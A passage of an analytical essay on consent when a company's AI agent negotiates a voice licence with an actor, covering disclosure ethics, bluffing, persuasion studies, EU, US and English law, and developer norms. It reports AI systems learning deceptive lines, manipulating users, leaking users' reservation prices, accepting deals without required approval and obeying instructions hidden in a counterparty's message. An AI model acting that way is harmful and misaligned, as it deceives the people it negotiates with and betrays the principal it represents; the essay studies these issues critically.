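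In the fourth study, people chose five times and saw the result each time. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, Box B was always empty, and the share of people who took it alone fell to 31% by the last round. The AI's predictions never changed, but its apparent accuracy, averaged over this group and one for which it always predicted the opposite, rose from 51% to 59%. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the participants may just have learned that the box was empty.

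The researchers think the AI label led people to treat their own choice as a sign of what was in Box B. By that reasoning, giving up the dollar made sense only if they thought the AI was right more than two thirds of the time. In the second study, people in the AI groups put its accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who gave up the dollar didn't trust it noticeably more than those who kept it. Some said they took one box to do the opposite of what the AI had predicted. If they were right about the prediction, Box B was empty and they would have left with nothing, so confusion about the rules may explain part of the effect.

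Naito and Shirado say that their participants were objectively free to take both boxes, so the results give us no reason to think that a forecast removes the ability to refuse. We also can't learn from them how a forecast affects someone who has never heard of it, like Mara. But they show that some people will give up money because of a prediction that nobody made. If a company used a made-up prediction to get people to agree to something, the deception would put their consent in doubt.

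An earlier study, *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024), found a different reaction to a real forecast. The researchers gave each of 754 people 200 points, worth £2, and let them share any number of them with a stranger. A model trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used facts such as age, income and number of siblings to predict whether each person would share at most a quarter, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. In testing, the model had been right 62% of the time.

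People who didn't see a prediction gave away 35.8% of their points on average, while people who received one directly from the AI gave 31.5%. On average, seeing the prediction did not significantly move people away from the predicted range, though the researchers had expected them to leave it to assert their freedom. Among people whose predictions came true, those who had seen the prediction gave less than those who hadn't. Perhaps they learned from the range how little they could give and still be normal. In a further analysis, people who generally dislike being told what to do did respond to the prediction by giving less than their predicted range.

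If the agent told Mara that its system expected her to accept, her reaction would be hard to guess. She might go along with the forecast or refuse in order to prove it wrong, and either way she would be responding to the forecast and not to the licence. Her answer would still be valid as long as she understood the terms. But if the agent claimed the system was never wrong, and she accepted because she thought resisting was pointless, the company could not rely on her consent, because it would have obtained that consent by lying to her about her freedom to refuse.

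## Must the system reveal what it knows about the person?

Mara knows what the licence allows and how much the company will pay. She doesn't know that the company's system has estimated her lowest price at $800, or that it chose midnight because her rent is due. Consent has to be informed to be valid. But ethicists wrote most of the rules about what to disclose for doctors and researchers, who seldom have a forecast of the patient's answer.

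### What does "informed" require?

On the standard view in medical ethics, researchers must tell people the material facts because people have to understand those facts to consent. Bromwich and Millum (2013) point out in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* that if this view is right, many trials that seemed ethical were not, because surveys keep finding that competent adults in clinical trials misunderstand important things researchers have told them.

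They think disclosure has another purpose. A researcher who knows only about a drug's risks A and B might tell a volunteer about both. Another researcher might also know about risk C but mention only A and B. The two volunteers would understand the same things, yet only the first seems to give valid consent. The second volunteer's consent fails because the researcher took over part of the decision by choosing which risks the volunteer could consider.

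Bromwich and Millum call it fraudulent disclosure when someone asking for consent knows a fact, has reason to think it would sway this particular person, and withholds or misrepresents it. The person asking need not mean any harm. If she gives the other person a fair opportunity to learn such facts, his consent can be valid even if he doesn't take that opportunity. In one of their examples, an asthma patient called Dawn gets bored with a clearly written consent form, stops reading and later signs it. She may have decided carelessly, but nobody withheld information from her.

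This account fits Mara's case, because she could understand every clause of the licence and still object to the gap between what the company knows and what it tells her. She would probably ask for more money if she learned that it had forecast her limit, but she would also ask for more if she knew that the licence is worth $2,800 to the company. If withholding that value were fraud, almost everyone who haggles over a used car would be committing fraud too.

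Bargaining therefore needs an exception, which could follow one that Bromwich and Millum describe. In their example, a research volunteer who has vowed never to support adulterers asks whether the researchers have been faithful to their partners. The answer would affect his decision, but the researcher may withhold it to protect people's privacy, as long as she tells him she is doing so. He can then decide whether to sign without knowing the answer. Buyers and sellers hardly need to announce that they are hiding their limits, because everyone expects it, but few people expect the other side to have a model of them.

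### Silence and bluffing

Negotiators often lie as well as withhold information. Sherwood, in *A Lie Is a Lie* (2021), describes Zach, who is selling a packaging machine that no customer has asked about and that his boss would almost give away. Zach tells a buyer, Abe, that other customers are interested and that his boss forbids discounts, and they settle on 20% off. Many people see nothing wrong with this. In one experiment Sherwood cites, MBA students playing a manufacturer knew that the part they were buying would be obsolete in three years. When the supplier asked how long the contract would last, 55% lied, 43% concealed the truth and 2% told it.

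Sherwood argues that these lies are as wrong as any others, and rejects the common defence that everyone at the table has tacitly agreed to them. If they had, Zach could do no harm by saying aloud that anything he says about his boss may be false. But Abe would then stop listening, and Zach lies because he hopes Abe will believe him. Sherwood also rejects the plea of self-defence, since a lie can hardly harm someone who sees through it.

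In *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, Strudler (2023) agrees that negotiators don't normally consent to lies, but he defends lies about reservation prices on other grounds. He imagines Paolo, a puritan who joins a poker game after announcing that nobody has his consent to lie to him. The others may still bluff, because Paolo knows how poker works and it would be unfair to make them change the game for him. He has assumed the risk. Strudler thinks that experienced negotiators assume the risk of bluffs about limits in the same way, as long as it is fair to expose them to it. He argues that this is usually fair because the other side can exploit anyone who reveals their limit first, and bluffing protects both sides equally.

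Bluffing protects the company more than it protects Mara. She can say that she would never sell for less than $1,500, but the agent estimates that she would accept $800 and need not believe her. She has no way to check the agent's claim that the company can't go above $900. Strudler says that bluffing guards against a party who would take unfair advantage of knowing the other's limit, and the company's estimate already puts it in a position to do that. Even if his defence justifies bluffing between two car dealers, it doesn't justify the company's bluff. If Mara accepts because she believes the bluff, the company should correct it and ask her again before it clones her voice.

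### When must the better-informed side speak?

Contract lawyers have long debated whether a party who knows that the other is mistaken has to say so. Kronman (1978), in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, argued that the answer depends on whether the party got its knowledge by deliberate effort or by chance. If a mining company pays for a survey and finds copper under a farm, a duty to tell the farmer would remove its reason to pay for surveys. The law has no such reason to protect the secret of a buyer who merely overhears that there is copper. By this test, Mara's company may keep quiet, because it spent money on its forecasts.

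*Mistake in Contract* summarises a refinement that reverses this result. Some information is productive, like the survey, which helps get copper out of the ground. Other information is redistributive, meaning it only helps one side take more of what is already there. Society gains nothing by encouraging people to look for redistributive information, so those who deliberately acquire it should have to disclose it. The forecast of Mara's limit is redistributive, since she would sell at any price above $800 anyway. If an actor's limit is above the company's usual offer, the forecast could be productive, because it could save the deal.

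It also matters whether Mara could have suspected that the company was hiding something. In a book reviewed in *Uncovering the Secrets of the Common Law*, Kim Lane Scheppele distinguishes shallow secrets, where a person knows the other side may be hiding something, from deep secrets, where the person has no idea. She predicts that courts will require people to disclose deep secrets, but shallow ones only if the two sides had very unequal chances of finding out. The company's maximum price is a shallow secret because Mara knows it may be willing to pay more than it offers. Its model of her is a deep secret if she has never heard of such systems. If she has, the model is a shallow secret, but she still can't inspect it.

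The model also differs from the copper because it is about Mara herself. She knows what she needs better than the system does, but the company is hiding from her that her finances determined the price. People tend to treat an offer as evidence of what something is worth, so she may take $900 for the going rate for a voice when it mostly reflects how little she would accept.

The system may also know things about Mara that she doesn't, such as that she skims contracts late at night. In a similar case discussed by Bromwich and Millum, Dr Singh learns at a conference that patients often mistake research for treatment designed to help them, but she goes on recruiting as before. Bromwich and Millum say that what she learned gave her a new power over patients' decisions, so she has to change how she explains trials. In the same way, if the company knows that many actors misread the clause on gambling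 adverts at 11:20 at night, it should rewrite the clause or send it at noon. Telling them they are bad at reading contracts would not be enough.

### Four things the company could tell Mara

| What the company discloses | What its agent might write |
|---|---|
| That she is dealing with an AI | "I am an AI agent." |
| That it has modelled her | "Our system has forecast how you will respond." |
| What the model says | "It estimates that you would accept $800." |
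| How the model shaped the offer | "We chose this price and deadline because it expects you to accept them tonight." |

Telling Mara that she is dealing with an AI is easy, and she may want to know before she confides in a friendly recruiter. But it probably won't make her harder to persuade. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written policy message and told them it was by an AI, told them it was by a human expert, or said nothing about who wrote it. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found the same in conversation. A chatbot moved British adults 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent one, though at least 98% of each group knew it was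 an AI anyway.

Warnings about tailoring have done little better. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of political adverts, some of which matched the reader's personality. Participants rated the matching adverts as more persuasive, and a pop-up saying that an advert seemed tailored to them had no meaningful effect. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, a label and a warning also failed to change choices significantly. Only 35.1% of the products that warned shoppers identified as promoted really were, counting shoppers who noticed no bias as zero. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about as much among warned shoppers as among the others, so warned shoppers had apparently not learned from the warning what they learned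 from the full explanation.

Telling Mara that the system has modelled her is still useful, even if it doesn't make the agent less persuasive, because it turns a deep secret (one she doesn't know exists) into a shallow one. Once she knows the price may be personal, she can ask how the company set it and find out what other actors received.

Showing Mara the model's contents would also let her correct mistakes, though she would have little reason to correct an estimate that was too high. It might help her notice tailored messages. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* gave participants information about their own personalities. Carrella and colleagues report that this made people better at spotting targeted adverts, but the study did not measure whether the adverts persuaded them less. But some people would rather not read what a system has inferred about them, and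 a forecast can influence a decision. The company should therefore show Mara her profile if she asks, but not force it on her.

The best evidence is for telling people what the system is trying to do. In the chatbot experiment, a third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. The chatbot moved this group only 6.3 points, about half as much as the others. People in this group argued back more but were not significantly angrier. The experiment disclosed the intent, the method and the concealment together, so we can't tell which mattered most. The effect may also wear off as people get used to such notices, and a company could write a misleading one.

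One objection is that explanations weaken good arguments as well as bad ones. The chatbot had instructions to use facts and evidence, so some participants may have resisted sound points. This is less of a worry in Mara's case, because the explanation doesn't weaken the good reasons for accepting, such as the money arriving by nine. It only removes the impression that $900 is the ordinary price and midnight an ordinary deadline.

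The company should therefore tell Mara that it has modelled her and, briefly, how the model shaped the offer. It may keep its $2,800 limit to itself. If it says nothing about the model, her consent is probably still valid, because she knows what she is permitting, what she will get for it and that buyers like to pay little, though Bromwich and Millum leave open how much control over someone's decision is too much. But the company obtained her consent wrongfully, because it withheld something she had no reason to suspect and would have acted on. If she asks whether the price depends on her finances and the agent says no, the company can't rely on her acceptance until it has told her the truth.

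### Did Mara agree to be modelled?

The company might reply that Mara has already agreed to all this. Last year she ticked a box letting a budgeting app share her data with partners for "personalised offers", which is how the company learned when her rent is due.

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, give reasons to doubt that such consent extends that far. They write mainly about generative AI, but they distinguish the data companies collect from the data companies infer, which people can seldom foresee. For example, the American retailer Target inferred from a teenager's shopping that she was pregnant and sent her adverts for baby products before her father knew. Pistilli and Trevelin also note that European data protection law requires consent to be specific and to cover each purpose. Someone who agrees to personalised offers probably expects discounts and doesn't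 expect a buyer to use the date her rent is due to pay her less.

More honest wording for the box would be that partners may estimate the lowest price she would accept and use it when they bargain with her. If she ticked that box, she could hardly complain about the modelling. But she would not have agreed to license her voice or to accept an unfair price for it. She might also find it hard to withdraw her consent later, because removing the influence of someone's data from a model already trained on it is difficult.

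However, predicting people without their permission is often harmless, and the company could have chosen midnight from other actors' answers alone. Mara's complaint is strongest if the company used facts she had given to someone else for another purpose. Even then, the complaint is separate from whether her consent was valid. If a friend had betrayed her secret to the company, she could blame them both, but that alone would not invalidate her consent to the licence.

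### An agent on Mara's side

Mara could also use her own AI agent. It could read the licence at eleven at night without getting tired, look up what other actors had earned and tell her that the deadline seems designed to stop her from waiting. Or it could negotiate directly with the company's agent, so that she never saw the flattery. But she would still need money for rent, and a worse agent would help her less.

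*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) tested this with 69 Anthropic employees, whose AI agents bought and sold their real belongings. In parallel versions of the market that mixed two models, some people had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. People didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

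*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) warns that consumers who use small models on their own devices could steadily lose out to merchants who use large ones. But a more capable agent does not always get its user more. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, earned an expected $2,782 as a buyer after accounting for its failed and irrational deals, compared with $2,059 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 tended to reach more balanced agreements. Mara may prefer balance to the $100 she gets now, but she can't assume that the most capable agent will best serve her interests.

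Her agent would also know her limit, the number the company most wants. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) includes a test in which an agent sells a used Honda for an owner who is asking $15,000 but would take $12,000. The owner tells the agent to keep the minimum secret, and the buyer starts by asking for the lowest acceptable price. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) ran a large set of such tests on 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Depending on the model, they revealed their user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations.

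Liu also measured how much a user can lose from a leak. A simple rule-based agent captured 70% of the available gain for its user, but none of it once Liu added a sentence stating the user's limit. The agent was negotiating against a script that offered exactly that limit and refused to move. The script was harsher than most AI negotiators today, but the system in Mara's case would behave much like it if it were certain of her limit.

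Her agent might even be easier to predict than she is. If it runs on a popular model, the company can buy access to the same model and rehearse the negotiation a thousand times before writing to her. The rehearsals would be less reliable if the agent had instructions the company hasn't seen, but the company could try out the likely ones.

### Whose consent does the agent give?

If Mara's agent accepts the licence, the consent has to be hers, because only she can waive her right to her voice. *Delegation Rights* (2026) takes a similar view of agents that use people's online accounts. The user sets the limits of the agent's authority, can withdraw that authority, and remains the party to the contract. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that it is a wrong for an agent to act beyond those limits.

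Suppose Mara tells her agent to license her voice for at least $1,400, for any adverts except gambling ones. She has consented in advance to a deal the agent makes on those terms while she is asleep, but not to one that pays $900 or allows gambling adverts. A company that reasonably relied on the agent's answer might have a legal claim, but it should stop using her voice once it learns of the mistake.

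Such mistakes seem common with the models Liu tested. His simulated users let their agents accept some terms without asking but required them to ask about others. Models made an agreement or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. When the other side hid an instruction in its message, the models obeyed it 5% to 57% of the time. If the company got a yes by hiding such an instruction, it would have no more permission to clone Mara's voice than if it had used a subliminal message on her.

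Delegation also makes it harder to withdraw consent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when one agent passes work to others, those agents may continue after the user has changed her mind. Mara could cancel at ten o'clock, and a second agent could still sign at eleven. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that users decide beforehand whether an agent may create others, and that a single cancellation should stop them all.

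Mara would be safer if she let her agent negotiate but made the final decision herself. In Project Deal, the agents closed deals without checking with anyone. That matters little for a bag of ping-pong balls, but Anthropic says agents shouldn't work that way in the real world. Mara's agent could negotiate all evening and then show her the price, the permitted uses and any clause it was unsure about. She would still have to answer by midnight unless the agent had also negotiated a later deadline.

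## Do current rules on AI persuasion protect consent?

Mara's own agent could protect her only as well as it bargains. Rules that bind the company could protect her whether or not she has an agent. Legislators in Europe and the United States have written several such rules, and AI developers have written their own for their models. Like the cooling-off rules, most of the consumer rules don't cover Mara, because they protect people who buy things for themselves.

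### The EU's AI Act

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both protect any person, so Mara's profession would not exclude her if the company used its system in the EU.

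*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* lists four things an authority must establish under Article 5(1)(a). First, someone marketed or used an AI system. Second, the system used one of the banned techniques. Third, the technique had the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Fourth, the resulting decision, which they would not otherwise have made, caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

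The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission mentions systems that learn to deceive because deception improves their performance, which is how the system at Mara's company came to use the false line about two remaining licences. A chatbot that gets facts wrong incidentally may escape the ban if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards. The company would struggle to argue that its false line was incidental, since the system kept it because it led people to accept.

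The true message that arrives at 11:20, when Mara is tired, is a borderline case. The Commission says manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors", and tiredness is surely one of those. But lawful persuasion falls outside the ban, and the company could say it only told her when the money would arrive.

The Commission's account of an informed decision is more demanding than most ethicists' accounts. It requires people to know their options, the risks of those options, and also "the possible effects of the AI system on their behaviour". Mara doesn't know that a system has modelled her, so by this standard her decision isn't fully informed even if she understands every clause. But not telling her about the model isn't a breach by itself, because the other conditions must also be met.

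Most versions of Mara's case would fail because she suffers too little harm. The midnight deadline costs her $170 on average, and even compared with the rival's full price she loses only $1,100. The Commission tells authorities to consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be reversed. Mara would have a better case if the agent had falsely promised to delete the clone after a year, because the harm from a permanent copy of her voice is hard to reverse.

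The ban's harm condition excludes some cases of invalid consent, because consent can be invalid even when nobody is harmed. A lie that does Mara very little harm can invalidate her consent without breaching Article 5(1)(a).

Article 5(1)(b) is easier to satisfy in one respect, because an authority need not show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The ban might therefore cover a completely truthful offer. But the Commission reads a "specific" economic situation as membership of a vulnerable group, such as people in extreme poverty, rather than one person's circumstances. Temporary unemployment or over-indebtedness may count, but trouble paying one month's rent probably doesn't.

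The company would add that it has not harmed Mara, since accepting is worth $100 more to her than refusing. An authority would have to compare her deal with a fairer one to find harm. The European Commission seems willing to make such comparisons, because one of its examples of harm is an insurer that charges poorer customers more for the same cover.

The legal scholar Tegan Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, criticised both bans while they were still a proposal. The draft covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of groups defined by age or disability. Cohen objected that the danger of manipulative AI lies more in its growing ability to find and exploit a particular person's weak points than in images too brief to notice. Legislators later added manipulative and deceptive techniques, which answers much of this objection. They also added groups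 defined by economic situation, but Cohen had already written that this change would not affect the analysis. Cohen was right in Mara's case, because a system can discover that she is short of money tonight even if she doesn't belong to any vulnerable group.

A company that breaches either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that obeying other laws can help a company show that it complied with these bans. That is reasonable when those laws protect the person concerned, but consumer law doesn't protect Mara.

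### False urgency in European consumer law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids traders to claim falsely that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush consumers into a decision. This practice is on a blacklist, so an authority need not prove that it affected anyone. For any other practice, the authority has to show that it is likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Even accurate information can be misleading under this test if the way a trader presents it distorts it.

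A false midnight deadline would be a clear breach of current rules if Mara were buying a sofa, but not when she licenses her voice for a living.

In November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the existing rules and add new ones for digital practices. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The proposal would also add a new blacklist, which the Commission could extend without new legislation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the list has ten entries, including false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. For certain cross-border breaches, the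 Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, so the proposal is not yet law.

The proposal would also treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. That could matter for the companion apps that use guilt or curiosity to keep people from leaving, since their users spend time but don't necessarily spend money.

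Article 13 of the proposal would forbid traders to personalise prices through profiling in a way likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect more data to find out. A company that had forecast a customer's need would probably have that knowledge, but one that let a system find profitable prices without labelling anyone as vulnerable could deny having it.

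The definition of vulnerability has already caused disagreement. The directive mentions age, credulity and mental or physical infirmity, and the new text adds any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the recognition that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, is more critical in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026). She argues that anyone can become vulnerable through financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness, which companies can infer from behaviour.

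Even a consumer with Mara's problem might not meet the new test, which is based on impaired judgement. Mara's judgement is fine, since she takes the better of her two options. The company can profit by underpaying her because her alternatives are poor.

Domínguez de Olazábal also objects that the proposal leaves too much work to users. It would let people turn off addictive features such as autoplay, but among consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that such features stay off until people turn them on. An off switch would be even less useful against an offer based on a prediction, because people would have to know about the prediction before they could turn it off.

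### American law

The largest American case about consent and interface design concerned Amazon Prime. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Amazon of using confusing checkout pages to enrol people in Prime without their consent and of making it hard to cancel. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime.

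The case relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which covers subscriptions and other online deals that keep charging people until they cancel. A seller must disclose the important terms before taking payment details, obtain express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC could therefore argue that a click on a confusing page was not informed consent to the charge, without needing a theory of manipulation.

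Amazon automatically refunded up to $51 to customers who had joined Prime through the disputed pages and hardly used its benefits, and nobody had to prove what each customer had understood. The refunds therefore also avoided the problem with the false praise, where nobody can tell which acceptances depended on the lie.

Mara isn't paying for a subscription, but the FTC can also act against other unfair or deceptive practices, and it has protected people who sell their work. In 2021 Amazon agreed to pay $61.7 million to settle FTC charges that it had kept tips meant for its delivery drivers, who were independent contractors. A false deadline sent to voice actors could plausibly count as deceptive too. If the midnight deadline were real, it would be harder to challenge, because the FTC would have to show that it caused substantial injury, that people could not reasonably avoid the injury, and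 that the deadline's benefits did not outweigh it.

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in 2025, generally requires businesses that set prices using an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state doesn't have to prove that the price was unfair. But the law covers prices that consumers pay, not what companies pay people like Mara, and consumers can't tell from the notice which data affected the price or whether the data raised it. Bills in Colorado have addressed pay as well as prices, which is closer to Mara's situation.

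A notice like New York's would at least tell Mara that $900 may not be the going rate.

### Is a manipulated contract binding?

A fine does not settle whether Mara is bound by the licence. In *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques*, Faraoni raises this question for England and Wales, where the AI Act does not apply, and notes that people may be manipulated into signing contracts even where manipulation is illegal. Faraoni looks for an answer in contract law's doctrines on defective consent and in consumer and data protection law.

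English contract law has no general defence of manipulation, so Mara would have to rely on an existing doctrine. Misrepresentation is the most promising. If a false statement of fact helped persuade her to sign, she can usually cancel the contract, even if the company believed the statement. This could cover the claim that two licences remained, a false deadline and the invented story about the producers. She could lose the right to cancel if she learned the truth and carried on with the deal.

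Undue influence covers people who abuse a relationship of trust or apply improper pressure. A recruiting agent that first wrote to Mara this evening has no relationship of trust with her. A companion chatbot she had confided in for a year might have one, if a court were willing to extend a doctrine that judges developed for relatives, advisers and religious leaders.

Neither doctrine deals well with a true message sent when Mara is tired. Economic duress requires illegitimate pressure, and English courts will not undo a bargain merely because its price is low. Negotiators have no general duty to disclose what they know, so the company could keep quiet about its forecast. English law therefore comes close to treating deception, but not mere timing, as undermining consent. But it gives Mara little help if her consent is valid but the company obtained it wrongfully.

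### What developers tell their models

AI companies also publish norms for how their models should influence people. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, permits appeals to emotion or self-interest only when they are accurate and relevant, and rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

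The test gives sensible results for the three messages to Mara. An agent could comfortably explain that it mentioned the nine o'clock payment because her rent is due, but it could hardly do the same for writing at 11:20 because she would be too tired to question the terms, or for praising her because she had just lost a part. Still, the test depends on what makes the agent uncomfortable, so it would be safer to ask whether Mara would object if she knew the agent's reasons.

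OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on whose purpose the influence serves. It forbids a model from steering users towards its own agenda by manipulating them psychologically or concealing relevant facts. This helps against a model with its own political views, but the agenda in Mara's case is the company's. The Model Spec's most explicit rule on tailoring forbids exploiting the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate their political views, but allows persuasive political writing for a general audience.

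Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has included harmful manipulation among the capabilities that call for extra safeguards. This category covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The harm from one underpriced voice licence would fall far below that threshold.

How much these norms protect Mara depends partly on her role in the conversation. Under Anthropic's constitution, a business that deploys Claude may not turn it against its users, for instance by creating false urgency. If Mara is chatting with the company's recruiting assistant, she is probably a user. If Claude is bargaining with her for the company, it should be honest and considerate towards her but need not represent her interests. Claude should not invent a deadline in either case, but as the company's negotiator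 it could withhold the $2,800 valuation.

A larger gap arises because the language model only writes the message. It could follow every norm and write Mara a courteous, accurate offer without any information about why the offer expires at midnight. Norms for language models can't prevent this unless they also require the model to find out the reason for the offer, or the developer imposes conditions on the businesses that use the model.

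Published tests show more about whether models can manipulate people than about how often they break these norms. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind tested a model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about policy, finance and health. The model used manipulative techniques when told to and could change people's beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used those techniques did not reliably predict whether they worked, so counting manipulative sentences would be a poor measure of the danger. Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study comes closer to testing compliance with the norms. Its chatbots promoted sponsored books and hid that aim when told to. An assistant that followed a disclosure test should have refused to hide it.

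### A right not to be manipulated

In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a right not to be manipulated, which would go further than most current rules. He regards manipulation as a kind of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. He thinks it often leaves people worse off because manipulators know less than their targets do about what would serve the targets. He would have the law start with the worst cases, such as tricking people into paying for something they have not knowingly agreed to.

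The obvious objection is that a broad right not to be manipulated would outlaw ordinary selling. A perfume advert hardly appeals to deliberation, and a shop assistant who says that a coat suits you may be thinking mostly of the commission. Cohen makes a related complaint about an earlier definition of Sunstein's, which describes manipulation as influence that does not "sufficiently" engage a person's capacity for reflection. Whoever applies that definition must largely decide for themselves what is sufficient. A company could not know in advance which compliments were legal, and an authority could choose its targets freely.

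Starting with the worst cases largely answers this objection, but it also makes the right less novel. Many of those cases already involve deception or charges without informed consent, as the Amazon case did. The right would add most where nobody has lied, as when a system finds the hour at which Mara reads least carefully. A narrow version could forbid companies from choosing a time or wording because it makes people less likely to understand the terms. It would still allow perfume adverts, and investigators could check for violations by comparing how well people understood the licence at noon and at 11:20.

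### Inputs, methods or outcomes?

A law meant to protect Mara could restrict the information the system has about her, the ways it influences her or the terms of their deal. The table shows how each restriction would apply to the $900 offer, assuming its deadline is real, and to the lie about the remaining licences.

| Rule | What an authority must check | $900 by midnight | "Only two licences left" |
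|---|---|---|---|
| No offers based on a person's need | The data behind the offer | Allowed if the company picks the night without her data | Not covered |
| No false deadlines or hidden tailoring | The messages and how the system chose them | Allowed if the company explains the tailoring | Forbidden |
| No price far below the market | What similar licences cost | Forbidden if similar voices cost much more | Not covered |

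A ban on using need would stop the company from buying Mara's rent date from a budgeting app, but the company could often do without it. Suppose each of 1,000 actors is short of rent on three nights a year, always the last night of a month. If the company wrote to all 1,000 on one of those twelve nights, knowing nothing about them individually, it would reach about 250 who were short. It could reach 500 with the forecast described earlier, but only eight by writing on random dates. The ban could also block help that Mara wants, such as faster payment when her rent is due.

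Rules about methods best fit the conditions of valid consent. An authority can read the messages and check whether expired offers come back the next day. A duty to disclose tailoring should require an explanation of how the model shaped the offer, since labels alone did little in the experiments. Even with that explanation, Mara might have to accept $900 because she needs the money for rent.

A rule about outcomes could regulate the price directly, without anyone having to reconstruct what information the system had. Suppose a law required the company to pay at least 80% of the usual price for comparable voices. If the usual price were $1,600, Mara would get at least $1,280. She would accept that immediately even if she could wait for the rival, so the midnight deadline would no longer cost her anything. The company would still make $1,520 at that price.

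The usual price is hard to determine. If the authority used only the company's own records, and the company had paid most actors $900, the minimum would fall to $720. The authority would also need prices from other buyers, but some voices are too distinctive to compare. A fair price also can't make up for a lie about what the licence permits.
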